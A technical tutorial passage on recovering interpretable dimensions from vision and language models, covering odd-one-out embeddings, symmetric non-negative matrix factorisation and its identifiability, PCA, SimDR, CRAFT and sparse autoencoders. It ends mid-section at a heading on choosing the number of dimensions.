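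The data still differ in that the human choices come from thousands of people and the network's from a single set of weights. Participants were also told to focus on the object, whereas VGG-16's activations respond to the whole photograph, including the background. To test whether the instruction matters, Mahner and colleagues gave 300 triplets to two groups, one told to judge the object and the other the entire image. The two groups' choices correlated at 0.872, statistically indistinguishable from the consistency of 0.874 within the object group. This suggests that the instruction makes little difference to people, although it doesn't show that people and the network give backgrounds the same weight.

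### Asking a model for its choice in words

Some models can answer the odd-one-out question directly. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested two such models, both since superseded, on the 4.7 million triplets from the human experiments. Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, a multimodal model that accepts images as well as text, received the photographs. ChatGPT-3.5 accepted only text, so it received the name and a short description of each object. The researchers extracted the choice from each written answer and fitted embeddings to these choices with SPoSE.

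The researchers chose to keep 66 dimensions for each model to match the number in an existing human embedding, so the equal numbers are not evidence that the models and people need the same number of dimensions.

Unlike simulated choices, Gemini's and ChatGPT's answers varied when the same triplet was repeated, even though Du and colleagues set the models to respond with almost no randomness. They repeated 1,000 triplets at least 14 times each and estimated from the variation that no embedding could predict more than 73.8% of Gemini's answers or 65.1% of ChatGPT's, compared with 67.2% for people. The fitted embeddings predicted 63.4% of new answers for Gemini, 56.7% for ChatGPT and 64.1% for people.

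Researchers can use a model's answers to study it even when its developer keeps its activations private. They need far fewer answers if they use fewer objects. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) collected 35,000 answers from each of 77 language models.

To answer an odd-one-out question, the model has to process the question, recognise the objects, choose a basis for comparing them and produce a sentence. An embedding of the answers describes the combined result of these steps for one particular wording of the question. The wording can matter. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) reports earlier findings that the conceptual structure of language models varies with the task. Du and colleagues told Gemini to focus on the object but gave ChatGPT no such instruction, and they expected the wording to have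 a negligible effect on their conclusions.

Llama 3.1, a language model, and Qwen2-VL, a multimodal model, have public internals, so their answers could be compared with their activations. For 48 objects, one similarity matrix was calculated from each model's answers and another from the cosine similarities between its activations. The two matrices correlated at 0.55 for Llama 3.1 and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL. In Qwen2-VL, the answers matched human similarities much better than the activations did (0.70 against 0.42), while in Llama 3.1 the difference was small (0.51 against 0.49).

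One possible explanation for the low correlation for Qwen2-VL is the choice of layer. Du and colleagues took activations from the last layer of the part that processes images, but the model's answers also depend on the language part that follows. Activations from a later layer might have agreed better with the answers. Even so, the result shows that an embedding of a model's answers cannot replace an embedding of its image representation.

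Gemini's embedding had no separate dimensions for red or black, although the human embedding had both. This shows that Gemini's odd-one-out choices seldom depended on these colours. Its activations may still distinguish red objects from black ones, and a question about colour might reveal this.

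## Factorising the similarity matrix directly

A researcher with a network's activations can skip the simulated choices and look for loadings whose dot products reproduce the similarities. The 162-network study used this approach, and SRF extends it to matrices with missing entries.

Both use non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of non-negative numbers by the product of two smaller ones. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) traces the method's popularity to a 1999 experiment with photographs of faces, in which the columns of one of the smaller tables turned out to show noses, ears and eyes. In the symmetric version, the second smaller table is the first, W, with its rows and columns swapped (the transpose, Wᵀ).

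### The objective

Let S be the similarity matrix of n images and W a table with n rows, r columns and no negative values. The cell of WWᵀ for images i and j is the dot product of their rows, wᵢ · wⱼ. The method looks for the W that minimises

½ Σᵢⱼ (Sᵢⱼ − wᵢ · wⱼ)²

Because the errors are squared, large similarities can dominate the fit. If S contains unscaled dot products, a 10% error adds 900 to the sum for a similarity of 300 but only 9 for a similarity of 30. The RBF kernel limits this imbalance by keeping all values between 0 and 1.

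In the 162-network study, W has 22,248 rows and 50 columns, or about 1.1 million loadings. The similarity matrix has more than 200 distinct similarities per loading, compared with about 12 choices per loading in the VGG-16 study.

With the RBF kernel, every image has a similarity of 1 to itself, so the squares of its loadings should add up to 1. But this is only one of thousands of entries in the image's row of S, so an image that resembles no other can have loadings close to zero on every column without adding much to the factorisation's error. The embedding will then contain almost no information about that image.

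SRF multiplies each squared error by a mask, which is 1 if the similarity is known and 0 if it is missing. The fitted loadings then predict the missing values. For example, suppose an image of a lime has a similarity of 0.8 to one of a lettuce and 0.5 to one of a frog, and the similarities of the lime, lettuce and frog images to themselves are 1, 0.64 and 0.25. A single column with loadings of 1, 0.8 and 0.5 fits all of these exactly and predicts that the missing similarity between the lettuce and the frog is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

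Mahner and colleagues compared the mask with two common ways of filling gaps, using the median or the values of similar items. The mask gave better predictions at nearly all levels of missing data, and filling the gaps before fitting made it harder to recover the true dimensions. A network's similarity matrix has no gaps, since researchers can calculate every similarity, but they can still use the mask to hide known values when choosing the number of columns.

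### How SRF finds the loadings

Finding all the loadings at once is hard because they multiply one another. It is much easier to find the best value for one loading while the others stay fixed, since the error is then a fourth-degree polynomial in that loading.

Suppose there is one column, the lettuce has a loading of 1, and we want the lime's loading x. The target is 1 for the lime's similarity to itself and 0.5 for its similarity to the lettuce. The part of the error that depends on x is proportional to

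(1 − x²)² + 2(0.5 − x)²

where the 2 appears because each pair occupies two cells of the matrix. The minimum is at x³ = 0.5, or x ≈ 0.79. This is a compromise between 1, which would fit the first target, and 0.5, which would fit the second. If the best value is negative, SRF uses zero. If the polynomial isn't convex, SRF replaces it with a convex one that is never lower, so that an update can't increase the error.

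To deal with missing pairs, SRF also keeps a working copy Z of the similarity matrix, without gaps, and a matrix Λ of accumulated corrections. It starts with random loadings between 0 and 1, sets Z to WWᵀ and Λ to zero, and repeats three steps:

1. Update the loadings one at a time so that WWᵀ comes closer to Z + Λ/ρ, where ρ is a constant that Mahner and colleagues set to 3.
2. Calculate the dot product R for each pair. Set Z to (S + ρR − Λ)/(1 + ρ) if the similarity S is known and to R − Λ/ρ if it is missing, and move any value outside the range of S to the nearest limit.
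3. Add ρ(Z − R) to Λ.

For a pair with a known similarity of 0.9 and a current dot product of 0.5, Z becomes (0.9 + 1.5)/4 = 0.6 and Λ becomes 0.3. The next target for the dot product is 0.6 + 0.3/3 = 0.7. If the loadings could meet every target exactly, the next two targets would be 0.75 and 0.79, and later targets would continue to approach 0.9. For a missing pair, Λ stays at zero and the target is the current dot product, so the pair has no influence on the loadings.

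The procedure can stop at a local minimum, where no small change reduces the error but a quite different W might fit better. Mahner and colleagues therefore run SRF from 30 random starting points and keep the most typical result.

### The rotation problem

Even a perfect fit may leave the columns undetermined. Let Q be a matrix that rotates or reflects the rows of W, so that QQᵀ is the identity matrix. Then

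(WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WQQᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ

and WQ reproduces S exactly as well as W does. If loadings could be negative, every W with two or more columns would have infinitely many equally good alternatives.

The symmetric version has the advantage of fixing the scale of each column. Fu and colleagues explain that when the two smaller tables can differ, a researcher can also stretch the columns of one and shrink those of the other without changing their product. Huang (2016), in *Constrained Matrix and Tensor Factorization*, points out that this isn't possible when both tables are W, because doubling a column would quadruple its contribution to every similarity. That leaves only rotations and reflections, and the question is how many of them the ban on negative loadings excludes.

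Two images with loadings (1, 0) and (0, 1), like the football and the lettuce in the first example, fix the axes completely. The ban excludes every rotation, and the only reflection it permits swaps the two columns.

Three images with loadings (2, 1), (1, 2) and (1.5, 1.5) are each at least 26.6 degrees from both axes, so we can rotate them by up to that angle in either direction.

| Image | Original loadings | After a rotation of 26.6 degrees |
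|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (2.24, 0) |
| B | (1, 2) | (1.79, 1.34) |
| C | (1.5, 1.5) | (2.01, 0.67) |

Both versions give similarities of 4 for A and B and 4.5 for the other two pairs, but someone naming the columns would probably describe them differently in each. In the original version, A is highest on one column and B on the other. After the rotation, all three images have similar loadings on the first column, which seems to represent what they have in common. The second column seems to represent what B has and A lacks.

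This problem also affects embeddings fitted to odd-one-out choices, since the predicted choices depend only on dot products. The penalty in SPoSE differs between rotations because it depends on the sum of the loadings. Here the sum is 9 for the original version and 8.05 for the rotated one, so the rotated one has the lower penalty. The opposite rotation, which exchanges the roles of A and B, also has a sum of 8.05. The penalty thus reduces infinitely many candidates to two, and neither is the original. SRF's objective has no such penalty, so its value is the same for all the candidates.

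### Which images fix the axes

With two columns, the axes are unique only if each column has a pure image, meaning one that loads on that column alone. If the purest images are at (1, 0.05) and (0.05, 1), the axes can still rotate by about 3 degrees, which would hardly matter to someone naming the columns.

The factorisation is unique, for any number of columns, if each column has a pure image. Mathematicians call this condition separability. According to *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025), it began as the "pure-pixel assumption" in aerial and satellite image analysis, where it meant that each material on the ground fills at least one pixel by itself. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) notes that most datasets don't satisfy it for both tables. Pure images are probably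 rare in image embeddings too, since a typical object in the first SPoSE embedding had non-zero loadings on 14 of 49 columns.

With three or more columns, the factorisation can be unique without pure images. *Theorems on Positive Data* (Laurberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2008) gives an example that amounts to six images whose loadings are the six orderings of (1, ω, 0). Every image loads on two columns, so none is pure. The factorisation is unique for ω = 0.1 and ω = 0.3, but not for 0.5 or 0.7. Huang shows that uniqueness is lost at exactly ω = 0.5.

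The alternative solution comes from a rotation that replaces each loading with two-thirds of the image's total loading minus the original loading. If the columns are "round", "green" and "food", a tennis ball might have loadings (1, 0.7, 0). Its total is 1.7, so its new loadings are (0.13, 0.43, 1.13), with the highest on the column that used to represent food. The same happens to every image, so the old "food" column now represents things that are round and green but not food. If ω were 0.3 instead of 0.7, the ball's first loading would become −0.13, which rules out this rotation. The rotation is possible only if no image has more than two-thirds of its total loading on one column.

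*When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* (2004), an early paper on uniqueness, required some of the data to be spread across the faces of the region where all values are non-negative, meaning that some loadings are zero. Huang, Sidiropoulos and Swami (2014), in *Non-Negative matrix factorization revisited*, found a weaker condition than separability, now called "sufficiently scattered". Its main part is that every vector x with

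x₁ + x₂ + … + xᵣ ≥ √(r − 1) ‖x‖

must be a sum of non-negative multiples of rows of W. For three columns, we can draw this condition. Divide each image's loadings by their total, and plot the image as a point in a triangle whose corners represent pure images. The smallest convex shape around all the points must contain the circle that touches the three sides of the triangle. A second part of the condition excludes borderline cases such as ω = 0.5. Images clustered in the middle of the triangle fail the test, and images spread along its sides can pass without reaching the corners.

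### Nested dimensions

Huang also proves that the factorisation is not unique if all the images with non-zero loadings on one column also have non-zero loadings on another. This matters for semantic dimensions because categories are often nested (all dogs are animals, for example).

| Image | "animal" | "dog" | First new column | Second new column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.28 |
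| Cat | 1 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both pairs of columns give the same similarities, 1 between the dog and the cat and 0 between the car and either animal. But the new columns describe "animals other than dogs" and "animals, especially dogs". We cannot tell from the similarities which description is right.

A column on which every image has a non-zero loading therefore also makes the factorisation non-unique, because every image with a non-zero loading on another column has one on this column too. The 162-network study mentions a related limitation, that an additive, non-negative decomposition cannot recover features that encode concepts at several levels of abstraction.

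### Are the columns determined up to their order?

If W is sufficiently scattered and reproduces S exactly, the similarities determine everything about W except the order of its columns. This is not true in general, as the examples with the three images and the dog show, so the 162-network study's description of the factors as "identifiable only up to permutation" does not always hold. The study uses this description to explain why it has to match columns before comparing two networks, which only requires the order to be arbitrary.

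It is hard to determine whether a real embedding is sufficiently scattered. Huang and colleagues proved that checking this condition is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large table. In his thesis, Huang searched approximately for violations in random tables with 300 rows and 20, 30 or 50 columns. He found none when 30% of the values were non-zero, and found violations in at most 3% of the tables when 70% of the values were non-zero. In another test, he multiplied random tables with 200 rows and 30 columns by their transposes and recovered the original loadings from the products almost exactly in all 400 attempts.

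These results are encouraging for sparse embeddings, but Huang placed the zeros at random. In an embedding of photographs, the zeros depend on how the properties are related, so nested columns such as "dog" and "animal" are much more likely than in a random table.

Real similarities also never fit exactly. Laurberg and colleagues proved that if the underlying factorisation is unique, sufficiently small noise causes only small errors in the loadings, but the theorem doesn't give a threshold for the noise. Even if only one W fits best, SRF may stop at a local minimum where W has different columns.

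### Recovering known dimensions

Mahner and colleagues tested SRF on similarity matrices made from simulated loadings. They drew each image's row of loadings from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces non-negative numbers that add up to 1. A parameter α controls how evenly this total is spread across the columns, from mostly one or a few when α is small to many when it is large.

SRF recovered the columns accurately when α was low or moderate, but less accurately as they became more diffuse and overlapping. We would expect this from the geometry, because a low α produces nearly pure images and a high α moves all images towards the middle. Noise reduced accuracy only modestly. None of these factorisations is strictly unique, since a Dirichlet distribution practically never produces an exact zero. Good recovery at low α therefore suggests that nearly pure images are enough in practice.

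In another simulation, Mahner and colleagues repeatedly took 50 objects and five columns from a SPoSE embedding, calculated the similarities between the objects and added noise. They then compared two ways of detecting each original column. Comparing the column with its matching SRF column was more sensitive than the usual method, which compares a matrix built from the original column alone with the whole similarity matrix. The advantage was greatest for columns that contributed little to the similarities, such as "orange" or "fluffy/soft".

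In both simulations, SRF was given the correct number of columns, and the similarities were sums of non-negative contributions, apart from the noise. A network's similarities might not have this form.

### CLIP and other real data

Mahner and colleagues also applied SRF to human judgements, brain recordings and one network, CLIP ViT-L/14, which learned to match images with text. For datasets with few or no missing pairs, the embeddings explained a median of 88% of the variance in the similarities, with a range from 61% for human odd-one-out judgements to 99% for one person's brain scans.

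The CLIP embedding had 40 columns for 1,854 images and an R² of 0.88. It included perceptual dimensions, such as colour, and semantic ones, such as animacy, which separates living creatures from other things, so the same method can find both kinds in a single network. But a high R² only shows that the columns reproduce the similarities well, and every permitted rotation would have the same R². If the embedding also has a column for birds, and every image that loads on it also loads on animacy, the division between the two columns is as uncertain as the one between "dog" and "animal". Mahner and colleagues also used only one image per object here, so some loadings may reflect the background.

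### When to factorise and when to simulate choices

Direct factorisation is usually the better choice for describing one network in detail or comparing many networks, because it keeps information that is lost when similarities are reduced to hard choices. In the 162-network study, each network's matrix includes all of the roughly 122,000 pairs of photographs that show the same kind of object, and the narrow kernel gives these close neighbours a strong influence on the fit.

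Odd-one-out choices are better if a researcher trusts the order of the similarities but not their exact values, or wants to use a similarity measure that can be negative.

Choices are also more practical for very large image sets. A matrix for a million images has a trillion cells and takes four terabytes at four bytes per cell, and SRF needs two more matrices of the same size for Z and Λ. A researcher can calculate the choices for a sample of triplets directly from the activations, without storing the full matrix.

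Comparing networks with people requires data in the same form, but a researcher can also get this by converting the human choices into similarities. For each pair of objects, Mahner and colleagues counted how often participants saw the pair (m) and how often they kept it together (c), then calculated the similarity as (c + 1)/(m + 2). A pair kept together in five of eight triplets has a similarity of 0.6. The added constants prevent extreme values for pairs with very few judgements.

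SRF produced 35 columns from 4.7 million human choices converted in this way, and these columns predicted 63.97% of new choices. The published SPoSE embedding, fitted to the choices themselves, predicted 64.12% with 66 columns. Converting the choices to similarities therefore lost almost no accuracy, and a researcher could apply SRF to data from both people and networks. The two matrices would still measure similarity differently, since the human values are frequencies of choices and the network's come from distances between activations.

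## Other reductions and what each recovers

SRF and VICE use a network's activations only to work out which images are similar, and each dimension they produce is a list of loadings, one per image. Most other methods decompose the activations directly. Many of these also give each dimension a direction, with one number per network unit, that researchers can use to edit the network.

Let A be the table of activations, with one row per image and one column per unit. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that several popular methods minimise the same error,

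‖A − UVᵀ‖²

Each row of U holds the coefficients of one image, and each column of V is a direction. If an image of a lime has coefficients of 1.2 on "food", 0.8 on "round" and 1.0 on "green", the method approximates its activations by 1.2 times the food direction, plus 0.8 times the round direction, plus the green direction.

The methods differ in their constraints. Principal component analysis (PCA) requires the directions to be orthogonal. Non-negative factorisation allows no negative values in U or V. K-means clustering assigns each image to a single direction, the centre of its cluster. A sparse autoencoder allows many directions but only a few non-zero coefficients per row.

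### Principal component analysis

PCA subtracts the average activations and finds the direction along which the activations vary most across images. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. For a given number of directions, PCA reconstructs the centred activations with the smallest possible squared error. It is quick to compute, and adding components leaves the earlier ones unchanged.

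The lime, the football and the lettuce from the first example show why the components can be hard to interpret. Here are their values on the two components, along with those of a brick added after the calculation.

| Object | Roundness | Greenness | Component 1 | Component 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lime | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Football | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.24 |
| Lettuce | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | −0.24 |
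| Brick | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.94 |

The first principal component accounts for 75% of the variance among the first three objects. It contrasts round things with green things, so the lime, which is both, gets the same value as the brick, which is neither. PCA avoids the rotation problem by always choosing the axes of greatest variance, but these may not be the axes people would name. Mahner and colleagues note that axes after the first few are often hard to interpret.

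The components can also change with the sample. If two of them have nearly equal variance, slightly different images can rotate them into new mixtures. Fel, Boutin and colleagues applied three methods to the penultimate layers of three networks, using 16,000 images for each of ten ImageNet classes. The results for one of the networks, ResNet50, were:

| Method | Relative reconstruction error | Share of coefficients that are zero | Mismatch between directions from different subsets |
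|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Non-negative factorisation | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

Non-negative factorisation reconstructed the activations almost as well as PCA, and its directions varied much less between subsets. The same was true in the other two networks. The researchers analysed each class separately, which puts PCA at a disadvantage. If every dog photograph shows a dog's head, the head adds little variance within the class, so PCA may miss it even though it would help to separate dogs from other classes.

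PCA is useful for checking how much variance lies in a few directions, or for compressing the activations before another analysis. It is a poor choice for naming dimensions, and it picks out the directions with the most variance, which may not be the ones the network relies on most.

### t-SNE and UMAP

t-SNE and UMAP turn the activations into a picture, usually with two dimensions, in which each image is a point. t-SNE converts the distances from each image into probabilities of picking every other image as its neighbour. It does the same for the points in the picture and moves them until the two sets of probabilities are as close as possible. UMAP links each image to its nearest neighbours and arranges the points so that linked images lie close together.

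Both methods depend only on the distances between points, so rotating the plot does not change the fit, and the axes have no meaning. Long distances in the plot are also unreliable. t-SNE heavily penalises separating neighbours but only lightly penalises placing dissimilar images too close together, so a wide gap between two clusters need not mean they are especially different.

These pictures are useful for spotting groups or mislabelled images, but a researcher should confirm any pattern in the original activations. For example, *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) grouped thousands of directions by their similarity in the full activation space and then coloured a UMAP picture by group.

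### SimDR

Similarity-driven dimensionality reduction, or SimDR, is an early attempt to find the part of a network's representation that predicts human judgements. In *Extracting low-dimensional psychological representations from convolutional neural networks*, Jha, Peterson and Griffiths (2020) used six sets of 120 images, including sets of animals, vehicles and fruits. Ten people had rated the similarity of each pair of images within a set.

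The network was VGG-19, a slightly deeper version of VGG-16. SimDR multiplies the network's 4,096 activations for each image by a matrix B, which reduces them to between 1 and 64 numbers. The predicted similarity of two images with activations x and y is the dot product (Bx) · (By). Training adjusts B to bring these predictions close to the human ratings, with a penalty on large weights.

With 64 dimensions, SimDR explained 64% of the variance in the ratings of animals, and with only six it explained 60%. The original activations explained 58%, and 64 principal components explained 47%. Results were weaker for other sets, and for vegetables the principal components did slightly better than SimDR (32% against 30%). An earlier method that learned one weight for each of the 4,096 units outperformed SimDR on every set, reaching 74% for animals.

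Because the axes of B can overlap, Jha and colleagues applied PCA to the reduced vectors before trying to name the dimensions. This also solves the rotation problem. For animals, the first principal component ran from non-mammals to mammals, and the fourth separated birds from other animals. For vehicles, the second component separated water transport from land transport.

Six dimensions may be enough to predict these ratings, but VGG-19 may use more to represent animals. If the network encodes the background of a photograph and the raters ignored it, SimDR's training can discard that information and still predict the ratings. The dimensions also depend on the domain, since models trained on one set predicted the others poorly. SimDR suits researchers who want to know which information in a network helps predict people's ratings. The VGG-16 study fitted the network's embedding without human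 data, so it could find dimensions that people don't share.

### Non-negative factorisation of the activations

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, used non-negative factorisation to explain why a network assigns images to a class. They took crops from images that the network had assigned to the class, recorded the activations and averaged them over positions. They factorised the resulting table into non-negative coefficients and directions, and looked at the crops with the highest coefficients on each direction. For the class "chain saw" in a version of ResNet50, the directions seemed to represent the engine, the blade, human heads, vegetation, jeans and tree trunks.

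If a crop's activations are approximately 2 times the blade direction plus 0.5 times the jeans direction, a researcher can subtract 2 times the blade direction, run the remaining layers and see how the score for "chain saw" changes. CRAFT uses a more general version of this test. It varies all the coefficients at random, feeds the reconstructed activations into the remaining layers and records the class score y. The importance of direction j is its total Sobol index,

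E[Var(y | all coefficients except j)] / Var(y)

This is the share of the variation in the score that remains, on average, when only coefficient j is free to vary. A direction with an obvious name can have an index near zero, which means the network hardly uses it for this class. In one example, ResNet50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel, and CRAFT traced the error mainly to directions for dirt and ski trousers.

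An SRF dimension can't be switched off in this way, because it has no direction in the network. A researcher would first have to fit a model that predicts the loadings from the activations, and the edit would then test that model as well as the dimension.

Direct factorisation is limited to non-negative activations, which rules out the final layers of most transformers. Its result also depends on the individual units, whereas a similarity matrix does not. CRAFT analyses one class at a time, so it tends to find parts and settings within that class instead of broad properties such as "animal" or "food".

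### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a small neural network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. Its encoder turns activations x into coefficients, and its decoder uses the coefficients to reconstruct x:

zₖ = max(0, wₖ · (x − b) + βₖ)

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here dₖ is the direction of feature k, and wₖ and βₖ determine how strongly the feature responds. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the coefficients, which leaves most of them at zero. A common variant, the TopK SAE, has no penalty and keeps only the K largest coefficients.

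The number of features m is usually several times the number of units, which suits layers with superposition. This is possible because only a few features are active at once. Choi and colleagues, for example, used up to 12,288 features for layers of 768 units, with about 32 to 128 active at a time.

Most recent work on vision uses transformers, which cut an image into patches and compute a list of activations, called a token, for each patch. Researchers usually train SAEs on tokens, so a feature shows both whether something appears in the image and where. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained SAEs on DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, using more than 250 million tokens from ImageNet. Their features included ones for the shadows of dogs, the edges of petals, and barbers but not their customers. An embedding with a few dozen dimensions would probably miss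 such details.

*Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to several networks by training one set of coefficients to reconstruct the activations of DINOv2, SigLIP (a network trained to match images with text) and an ImageNet classifier. Each network had its own encoder and decoder, and the coefficients from any one network had to reconstruct the activations of all three. The shared features ranged from colours and basic shapes to objects and groups of objects.

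A single property can also be spread over many features. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, found that features for things like grass or a staircase often had holes in the middle of the region they should cover, and other features filled those holes. One cause is that the training objective treats each patch separately and ignores its position in the image. Adding a term that encourages neighbouring patches to share features improved recovery of known features in 288 of 300 tests on synthetic data. On DINOv2, the features then covered regions more completely, but reconstruction was somewhat less accurate.

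### Several methods on the same network

Fel, Lubana and colleagues also compared SAEs with older methods on DINOv2, using 2,000 directions for each. They measured agreement between training runs by matching the directions one to one and averaging the cosine similarities of the matched pairs.

| Method | Variance explained | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 |
| SAE with a sum penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 |
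| Semi-non-negative factorisation | 67.4% | 0.93 |
| Convex non-negative factorisation | 55.5% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 |

Both factorisation variants accept signed activations. The semi-non-negative one allows negative values in the directions, and the convex one builds each direction as a weighted average of real activations. The archetypal SAE, which the researchers introduced, also builds its directions from such averages, and its relaxed version allows small deviations from them.

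They then made collages of four objects from sets of 9 to 20 and tested whether each object had a dimension that was high only when that object was present. Each method had as many dimensions as there were objects. On DINOv2, accuracy was 80% for PCA, 81% for the TopK SAE, 83% for semi-non-negative factorisation and 95% for the archetypal SAE. Always answering "absent" would score 56% with 9 objects and 80% with 20, so most of these methods did not separate the objects well. The comparison did not include an embedding fitted to similarities or choices.

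### Do SAE features recur between training runs?

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, argue that runs of the archetypal SAE agree closely because they all start from the same directions, the centres of clusters in the activations, while ordinary SAEs start from random ones. Brzozowski and Chung repeated the comparison on DINOv2 with images of rabbits, but measured the average cosine distance between matched directions, which is lower when runs agree.

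| SAE | Starting directions | Distance between runs | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Random | 0.433 | 57.3% |
| Archetypal | Shared | 0.243 | 54.2% |
| Ordinary | Shared | 0.068 | 57.0% |

Runs of an ordinary SAE with shared starting directions agreed better than runs of the archetypal one, so the agreement did not require the averaging constraint. In a language model, Brzozowski and Chung also started archetypal SAEs from different random directions. The distance between runs fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 for the archetypal SAEs, while it fell to 0.17 for ordinary ones. They used a single class of images and did not vary the training settings, but the results are strong evidence that agreement means little unless the runs start from different directions.

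They also found that cosines can exaggerate agreement. Subtracting the average activations reduced the mean cosine between cluster centres in DINOv2 from 0.30 to nearly zero. The published code for the archetypal SAE omits this subtraction, although the paper describes it. The high scores of convex factorisation might be inflated for the same reason, because its directions are also averages of activations.

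Choi and colleagues improved agreement between runs even though the runs started from different random seeds. They suspected that the encoder caused part of the disagreement, because a single pass through it doesn't find the best coefficients for the current directions. Their method, ConSDL, replaces the encoder with a separate optimisation for each token. Across two vision and two language networks, the average cosine between matched directions was 0.84, which is 17.6% higher than the average for six types of SAE. In CLIP, about 9,000 of ConSDL's 12,288 features recurred with a cosine above 0.7, compared with about 4,000 for an ordinary SAE. ConSDL is slower to train.

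Two features with similar directions can still respond to different parts of an image, so Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared the effects of removing them. Li removed one feature from every token, ran the later layers and recorded the change in the output, then did the same with the matching feature from another training run. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

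Only 12% of pairs passed in the middle layer of DINOv2, compared with 41% in a late layer of SigLIP and 70% in a late layer of DINOv2 with half as many features. No pair passed when the matches were random. In the middle layer, 208 of the 512 pairs that matched well on both encoder and decoder directions failed. Using a weighted combination of all the second run's features raised the number of passes only from 304 to 345, so splitting explains few of the failures. Li trained each SAE on just 4,000 images, and more data might improve the results.

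A feature can have a plausible explanation and still not recur, as *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports for language models.

### Choosing a method

SAEs are the best choice for fine detail, for locating a property within an image, or for editing a network, if the researcher checks the features across several training runs. They are less practical for comparing many networks. Mahner and colleagues chose to decompose similarities in their 162-network study partly because SAEs would have required them to align the activation spaces and match thousands of features.

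In the table, "directly editable" means that the method provides a direction that a researcher can remove from the activations.

| Method | Input | Main constraint | Typical number of dimensions | Are the axes unique? | Directly editable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | Activations | Orthogonal directions of greatest variance | A few to dozens | Yes, apart from sign, unless variances are equal | Yes, but a direction often mixes properties |
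| t-SNE, UMAP | Distances between images | Neighbours stay close | 2 or 3 | No | No |
| SimDR | Activations and human ratings | Few dimensions, chosen to predict the ratings | 6 to 64 | Only after a further PCA | Yes, in principle |
| Activation factorisation (CRAFT) | Non-negative activations | No negative coefficients or directions | About 20 per class | Only under certain conditions | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations, usually of patches | Few active features per token | 2,000 to 32,000 | Not in practice, as features vary between runs | Yes |
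| SPoSE, VICE | Odd-one-out choices | Non-negative, sparse loadings | 49 to 70 | Not in general | No |
| SRF | Similarity matrix | Non-negative loadings | 2 to 268 | Only under certain conditions | No |

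## Deciding how many dimensions to keep

The number of columns affects what each column means. Suppose an image set contains equally many photographs of dogs and birds, with a similarity of 1 between photographs of the same kind and 0.5 between a dog and a bird. These loadings fit the similarities as well as possible with one, two or three columns:

| Number of columns | Loadings of each dog | Loadings of each bird | Likely names |
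|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 | "animal" |
| 2 | 0.97, 0.26 | 0.26, 0.97 | "dog", "bird" |
| 3 | 0.71, 0.71, 0 | 0.71, 0, 0.71 | "animal", "dog", "bird" |

With one column, the embedding predicts a similarity of 0.75 for every pair, so it doesn't distinguish the two kinds. Two and three columns both reproduce the similarities exactly, so the fit alone gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

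### Starting with too many columns

Muttenthaler and colleagues start VICE with more columns than they expect to need, 100 in their experiments, and remove the extra ones. They use each loading's fitted mean and standard deviation to calculate the probability that the loading is above zero. They keep a column only if this probability is at least 95% for more than five objects. They took the cutoff of five objects from studies in which people list the properties of objects.

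The probability reaches 95% when the mean is about 1.64 standard deviations above zero. If a lime's loading on "green" has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the probability is 91%, so the lime doesn't count. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the probability is 98% and it does. Standard deviations shrink as the number of choices grows, so a larger dataset can increase the number of columns kept even if the means stay the same.

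Fitting stops when the number of remaining columns has not changed for 500 passes through the data. Muttenthaler and colleagues preferred this to stopping when predictions no longer improve, because they wanted a stable number of dimensions. In preliminary tests, the starting number of dimensions made little difference as long as it was large enough. SPoSE also removes columns after fitting, but the user sets the threshold, which Muttenthaler and colleagues criticise as arbitrary.

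Mahner and colleagues say they reduced VGG-16's 150 columns to 70 with the procedure from the VICE paper, but the formula they print is different. Taken literally, it would remove columns where hardly any loadings are near zero and keep a column made up entirely of zeros. The printed formula is probably a mistake, so the rule in the VICE paper is the one to follow.

A fixed threshold of five is easier to pass when there are more images. Six is 0.3% of the 1,854 objects in the human data but only 0.02% of the 24,102 photographs in the VGG-16 study. That study used 13 photographs per object, so a dimension could be kept because of six photographs of one kind of object, such as limes.

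The test also treats each loading separately. If rotating two columns fits the choices equally well, many loadings could change together, but the separate standard deviations don't reflect this. A column can therefore pass easily even though the data don't determine its direction.

### The scree test and parallel analysis

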